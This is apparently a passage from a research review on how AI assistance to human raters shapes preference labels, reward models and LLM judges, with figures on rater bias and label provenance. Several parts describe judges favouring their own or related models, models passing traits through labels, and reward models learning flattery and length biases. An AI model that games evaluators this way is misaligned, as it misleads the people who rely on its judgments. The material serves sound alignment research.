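All the groups favored longer answers, and the non-experts did so almost as much as the model. A developer who saw a length preference of 0.37 in assisted labels could not tell whether the raters had followed GPT-4 Turbo or were simply inexperienced. Formal language distinguishes the groups slightly better. The comparison is far more useful between assisted and randomly chosen unassisted labels from the same raters, because a preference that appears only in the assisted labels must have come from the assistance.

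Movva and colleagues stress that their features correlate with people's choices but may not be the reasons for them. In one dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, even though three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The mentions were mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including on questions about the environment. In that case, training would have introduced the fault even though the labels were right. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes in words what a reward model favors, so a developer could look for traits that appear in that description but not in a description of the labels.

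Descriptions can also guide a repair. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because users preferred an answer with unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes before training a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other tests.

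### When the assistant, the trained model and the judge are related

After a repair, developers often use another language model to judge whether the system has improved. If the judge comes from the same family as the assistant, it may share the preference that caused the fault.

One form of this problem is self-preference, in which a model favors its own answers, and it can begin during labeling. If one answer in a pair comes from the assistant's own model family, the assistant may suggest that answer for its style, and raters who follow the suggestion pass the preference on to the reward model. A developer can check for this only if the log records which model wrote each answer.

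In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined a less obvious form of favoritism, in which the judge favors models that learned from it or from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers measured how far the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the win rates both judges gave that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

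| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which supplied preference labels instead of answers | 5.2% |

These figures are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The last row is the closest to assisted labeling. Its score is much lower, as expected when the student learns from a choice between two answers rather than from the judge's own text. No person took part, so labels that people made with a model's help might have an even smaller effect. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero. That doesn't prove either judge was fair, because two judges with the same bias would also agree.

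The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased would reveal little. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students had inherited a recognizable style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove that style, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that labels chosen by a model can pass on some of its traits even when the answers are unrelated to those traits.

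A developer who repairs a reward model may wrongly conclude that the repair failed. Suppose the assistant favored long answers and the developer has removed that preference from the reward model. A judge from the assistant's model family may score the old version higher, and so may a test whose answer key came from raters who saw the assistant's suggestions. A judge from an unrelated family is a better choice, and new labels from unassisted people are better still. To choose an unrelated judge, the developer has to know the assistant's name and version and which models the assistant's training data came from.

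### Repairing a fault without finding its cause

Some repairs work without these records. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering version was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general test held up. *From Constitutions to Control* fits a reward model whose weights people can read and prevents the weight on flattery from being positive. Before that constraint, the model had learned a positive weight from labels made by Gemma, even though Gemma's written instructions discouraged flattery.

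For a developer with no logs, this may be the best option, and it takes less work than an investigation. But it corrects only the faults that someone has named, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias tends to push a reward model toward others. It cites an experiment in which two ways of reducing the reward for length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

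Such a repair also does not change how raters work, so if the assistant model caused the fault and stays in the interface, the next batch of labels will contain it again.

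## Whether assisted feedback reflects human judgment

Developers who train a model on preference labels often say that the model follows human judgment. Their reasoning, which they seldom spell out, has four steps:

1. A person made the final choice between two answers.
2. The choice expresses that person's judgment.
3. The label records that judgment.
4. Training passes the judgment on, so the model follows it.

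Each step can fail even when raters work without AI assistance. Assistance adds new ways to fail, mostly in the step from a choice to a judgment. Missing records make the failures hard to detect.

### From a choice to a trained model

A person usually made the final choice, except where a reward model later reversed or replaced the label, as in the method that Xu and colleagues tested. But this is very weak evidence that the label reflects human judgment, because a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict has also made the final choice.

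We would normally check whether a choice expresses someone's judgment by asking for their reasons or seeing whether they stand by it. In Wu's experiment, people rarely noticed that they were explaining an answer they had rejected, which shows that this test is weak. Some explanations still described the answer the person had chosen, so part of the original judgment survived. In others, people praised things that appeared only in the rejected answer. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although that information was wrong.

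Earlier research that Wu cites found that such swaps can also change people's later preferences. Misleading people about which face they had chosen affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. A suggested verdict might similarly lead a rater who accepts it without much thought to sincerely hold that view soon afterwards, although Wu did not test suggested verdicts.

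Even when a choice expresses a judgment, the label doesn't record the reasons for it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One answer reassures the user, another recommends a doctor, and a third lists serious diseases. A rater's preference depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and sparing the user anxiety. A critique that discusses only accuracy could lead the rater to put accuracy first, and the label would not show this.

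Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Legal precedents develop slowly, one case at a time, so others can review and correct them. A model trained on raters' choices can repeat them across millions of conversations as soon as a developer releases it.

The last step, training a model on the labels, is also unreliable. Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model keeps some of its base model's values. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models can closely reproduce how raters weigh competing principles, but that RLHF may not transfer this weighting to the language model.

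Wu's experiments with reversed labels show how easily a developer could miss bad labels. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed half of them, the answers the reward model picked from up to 64 candidates were no better than random picks, yet its scores for those picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs they are on. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest pairs changed the smaller reward model's preference on 40% of pairs, while reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs changed it on 23%. Suggestions probably sway raters most on close pairs, where errors have the largest effect. But Wu's figures do not measure the effect of suggestions, because a suggestion changes only some labels and often improves them.

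### Three roles for raters

Whether a label expresses the right judgment depends on whose judgment the developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters can play.

In the first role, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The designers may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

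Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something new. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. The designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence just because it conflicts with their own opinion.

Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single contractor lacks this authority, but a random or representative group might have it, provided the designers agree to accept its decisions.

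Coyne does not discuss raters who see a model's output. The table extends the argument to them.

| Role | How assistance can undermine it | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The assistant applies standards that the designers do not share | The assistant's version and instructions; how often designers agree with assisted labels |
| Evidence about facts | Raters repeat the assistant's errors | What each rater saw; a first judgment or an unassisted holdout; accuracy on items with known answers |
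| Evidence about a community's views | Raters report the assistant's view in place of their own | How the developer recruited raters; each rater's unaided answer, including minority answers |
| Authority | The developer steers the decision through the assistant | How the developer chose raters; who wrote the assistant's instructions; any later change to the raters' decisions |

AI assistance is easiest to reconcile with human feedback when the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment. An assistant that knows the designers' policy may help raters judge as the designers would, so a large influence on labels could be a good sign. But if the assistant comes from another company, the raters may extend that company's judgment instead.

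AI assistance is much harder to reconcile with treating raters as authorities. Coyne argues that a developer can't consistently treat raters as both authorities and extensions of itself, because choosing raters who agree with it and overruling them when they differ would remove the independence that authority requires. A developer also reduces that independence, though less visibly, when it writes the assistant's instructions and shows the assistant's verdicts to a supposedly independent panel. Advice need not be a problem in itself. Legislators often take advice, but they usually know who is advising them and can ask someone else.

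Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer says it deferred to raters but kept much of the control. Responsibility for harm then appears to shift to the raters. Unrecorded AI assistance could have the same effect by accident if the people who describe the data don't know what the raters saw.

### The case for informed judgment

The best argument for assistance is that a hurried guess may not reflect what the rater cares about. Suppose a rater has two minutes to compare two answers about a child's painkiller dose. Working alone, the rater picks the one with the warmer tone. An assistant then finds the manufacturer's leaflet, which shows that the warmer answer gives double the safe dose, and the rater switches. A developer who accepted only unaided labels would train on the original mistake. Although the assistant caused the change, the rater cared about the child's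 safety from the start, and the new label reflects that better than the old one did.

Experimental evidence supports this argument. In the study by Shi and colleagues, both forms of assistance raised the accuracy of three-person panels by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. Skywork's ablation suggests that assisted labels can also train better reward models.

The argument depends on the assistant supplying true and relevant information. In the same study, showing raters three candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps because the assistant could not search the web. The table gives the results for all 3,957 questions.

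| Assistance | Overall accuracy, unaided and assisted | Accuracy where the model was wrong, unaided and assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Answers partly filled in by Gemini | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Panels that saw Sonnet's candidates were about as accurate overall as unaided panels, but they were right much less often where Sonnet was wrong. Out of every 100 questions, unaided panels were right on about 13 that Sonnet got wrong, and assisted panels on about 7. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so assistance may not account for the whole drop.

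The raters who saw three candidates could not tell which one the model favored, but they still tended to choose it. When the model's favorite was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a test about deceptive models, and 16% did on a test about values in conversation. Many of the others had presumably read the rationales and found a wrong one convincing. They would probably call the judgment their own, and in a sense it was, but it was not better informed.

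The argument is therefore stronger when the AI gives raters evidence without a verdict, which improved accuracy in the Google DeepMind experiment without causing over-reliance. It is weaker when the AI gives a verdict with reasons, because a rater who lacks the time or knowledge to judge the answers may also be unable to judge the reasons.

### Losing independent and minority views

Assistance can make each rater more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and raters err independently. The majority is then right 78% of the time with three raters and 90% with nine. If all of them follow a suggestion that is right 75% of the time, each rater improves by five percentage points, but the majority is also right only 75% of the time, however many raters there are. Real raters follow suggestions only some of the time, so the loss would be smaller.

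The loss also affects developers who combine human and machine labels. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the model's answer unless the rater is more confident. The rule already chose the model's answer on 60–70% of questions, so it gained little when the model helped raters answer correctly. With three candidate answers, it still lost 7.2 points on questions where the model was wrong. Raters help such a system most when they notice what the model missed, and assisted raters did this less often.

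On many questions, the view that the group loses is a minority's. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any part of an AI system's development that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Their examples include majority voting and a narrow choice of raters. They link such practices to systems that wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic. An AI suggestion shown to every rater could suppress disagreement before anyone votes.

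For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, while 20%, mostly from one community, prefer B because A contains a phrase they find insulting. The assistant suggests A, and half of the 20% go along with it. The majority's choice stays the same, and a supervisor would see only that agreement had improved. But the gap a reward model learns between the scores of A and B grows from about 1.4 to 2.2, and half of the evidence of objections to the phrase disappears.

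Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that disagreement is also a reason to have less confidence in a dataset and in systems trained on it. Agreement is more convincing when people reach it by different lines of reasoning. Ten raters who read the same critique may all follow the same line of reasoning.

Not all disagreement is worth keeping. Some of the 20% might have misread the question, and a good critique would correct them. Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only relevant disagreement, and they suggest that people share their justifications as well as their verdicts. An assistant could help by showing raters the reasons dissenters gave. This might protect minority views better than a majority vote among people who never learn why others disagreed.

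### Unaided raters are inconsistent too

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even without AI assistance, many labels don't express a genuine preference. Since the 1960s, researchers have found that people answer survey questions they have no opinion on, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. In one dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the same person scored a "Hello" and its polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

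Much of Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts. The ratings are not preference labels, because people rated single prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

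Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts, but a simulation in their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them rated the prompt as harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The reported 18.6% is close to the sum of the two (28 of 150), so 11% is probably the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

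The measure of consistency can also mislead, because it compares how much a rater's scores vary within a topic with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 20 will look very consistent, while one who separates mild prompts from serious ones within each topic will look inconsistent, even though they may have judged more carefully. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, and some of them may have treated whole topics as dangerous.

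Still, the contradictory scores for identical or equivalent content are hard to dismiss. Buyl and colleagues likewise found that raters in two safety datasets often used their discretion arbitrarily. A developer can't assume that labels made without AI assistance express settled preferences.

If a label is partly a reaction to wording, its provenance could seem less important, because little may be lost when an AI suggestion replaces it. A careful critique might even help raters judge more consistently by showing that two differently worded requests are equivalent.

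If people form their preferences from whatever stands out, an AI assistant's suggested verdict is likely to affect them strongly, because it may stand out more than anything else on the page. Unlike random inconsistency, this effect does not average out over many labels. The weaker people's own preferences are, the more their labels may depend on the assistant, so a developer has more reason to record what it showed them.

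Provenance also affects how well repeated items identify unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. However, a rater who sees the same model suggestion both times can be perfectly consistent by accepting it twice. A developer who removed inconsistent raters without knowing who had assistance would tend to keep those who followed the model most closely. Hiding the suggestion both times would avoid this.

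Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a valid preference but does not guarantee one. Unaided labels are similarly limited. They provide a baseline for measuring the influence of AI assistance, but they don't have to be correct or even very stable to do so.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

When a question has a correct answer, a developer can make up for some missing provenance by checking the labels. If pharmacists examine a random sample of labels about drug doses and find that 95% of the assisted ones are right, compared with 80% of the unaided ones, the developer has a good reason to use assistance, however much it influenced the raters. The developer would still want to know what the raters saw, to find the cause of the remaining errors.

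Such checks are not always available. Jain and colleagues note that some fields may already lack a good way to get reliable reference answers. They say researchers may need new ways to establish what is correct if people can no longer distinguish a model's ratings from those of experts. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters on factual questions as well as subjective ones. Medical specialists can disagree about clinical data for good reasons, and their independent opinions are useful even though there is a correct answer.

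A label that prefers a cheerful tone to a neutral one can't be checked against an answer key. A developer may be able to poll more people, but the poll can show the assistant's influence only if those people judge without the assistant. Most of the evidence that such a label reflects the right people's judgment therefore comes from its history.

Coyne recommends that raters' role depend on the question. On style, they should usually extend the designers' judgment, since the company is entitled to decide how its product sounds. On factual accuracy, they should supply evidence, and on offensiveness, evidence of what a community thinks. On politically controversial questions, they should have authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although who won is a matter of fact, the public arguably deserves a say in whether the chatbot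 answers.

A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate, polite and willing to address a political question, but a single preference label does not separate these reasons. Coyne proposes that developers collect judgments on each quality separately. They could then offer different help with each one. For example, raters might record which tone they prefer before seeing any model output, and then read evidence about accuracy. This would take longer than a single comparison, but developers could use a model's help with facts without letting it determine judgments of taste.

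### Claims a developer could make

Developers use the phrase "human-annotated" whether or not raters could consult chatbots, so it is too vague to describe assisted labels. The table lists four more specific claims, in descending order of how much of the judgment they credit to people. The last column applies Coyne's roles, although Coyne does not grade claims this way.

| Claim | Record it needs | Roles it can support |
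|---|---|---|
| "People chose unaided" | A log showing that no model output appeared before the choice; the rule on outside chatbots and how the developer enforced it; any use of models to select or filter pairs | Any, if the raters are suitable for it |
| "People chose after seeing evidence" | The exact evidence and how the assistant selected it; confirmation that raters saw no verdict; an unassisted holdout | Extension; evidence about facts; authority, if raters can seek other evidence |
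| "People approved a model's verdict" | The verdict, the model's version and its instructions; each rater's final choice; an unassisted holdout; results on deliberately wrong verdicts, where a right answer exists | Extension; evidence about facts, if raters catch most of the wrong verdicts |
| "People checked a sample" | How the developer drew the sample; whether checkers saw the model's label first; how often they disagreed with it; the origin of every label | Extension; evidence about facts, if the error rate is low |

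The order does not reflect quality. Labels from people who read good evidence may be more accurate than those from people who worked alone, and a model's verdicts may be more accurate than either.

Nobody can fully prove that raters chose without AI help, because logs don't record what raters do on their phones. A developer can more easily defend the statement "we showed raters no model output and prohibited chatbots", followed by an explanation of how it enforced the rule. The developer should also say if a model chose which pairs people judged or which labels to keep.

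A developer who claims that people chose after seeing evidence must be strict about what counts as evidence. Quotations from a leaflet count. If raters saw a critique of only one answer, or saw an answer marked "incorrect", the developer should disclose this or make the weaker claim that the raters approved a verdict.

A low rejection rate is weak evidence that people reviewed a model's verdicts well. If raters reject 2% of them, the model may be excellent, or the raters may be approving most verdicts without checking them. On factual questions, a developer can plant wrong verdicts and count how many the raters catch. The planted errors should include subtle ones, which Beck's raters often missed. On questions of value, there are no known errors to plant, so the developer has to rely on the holdout.

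Checking a random sample of labels can show roughly how often people would disagree with a model across the whole dataset, but it corrects only the labels they check. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pairs, and people judge a random 500 of them without seeing its labels. If they disagree with 40, or 8%, the margin of error is about 2.4 points. Correcting those 40 would leave roughly 8,000 labels that people would probably have chosen differently. Some of these would be ordinary differences of opinion, since people also disagree with each other. If the checkers had seen the model's labels first, they would probably have disagreed less often, making the estimate too low.

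A developer can make further use of the checked sample if the dataset keeps human and machine labels apart. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the two as separate sources, allows for the machine labels being biased, and reports better results than those from simply mixing them.

Most large datasets would need more than one claim. A developer with 100,000 labels might report that people chose unaided on 30,000 pairs, saw evidence on 50,000, and approved a model's verdict on 15,000. If the remaining 5,000 came from a vendor that supplied only a rater's account name for each label, the developer can say that someone used those accounts to enter the labels, and that it does not know what help that person had.
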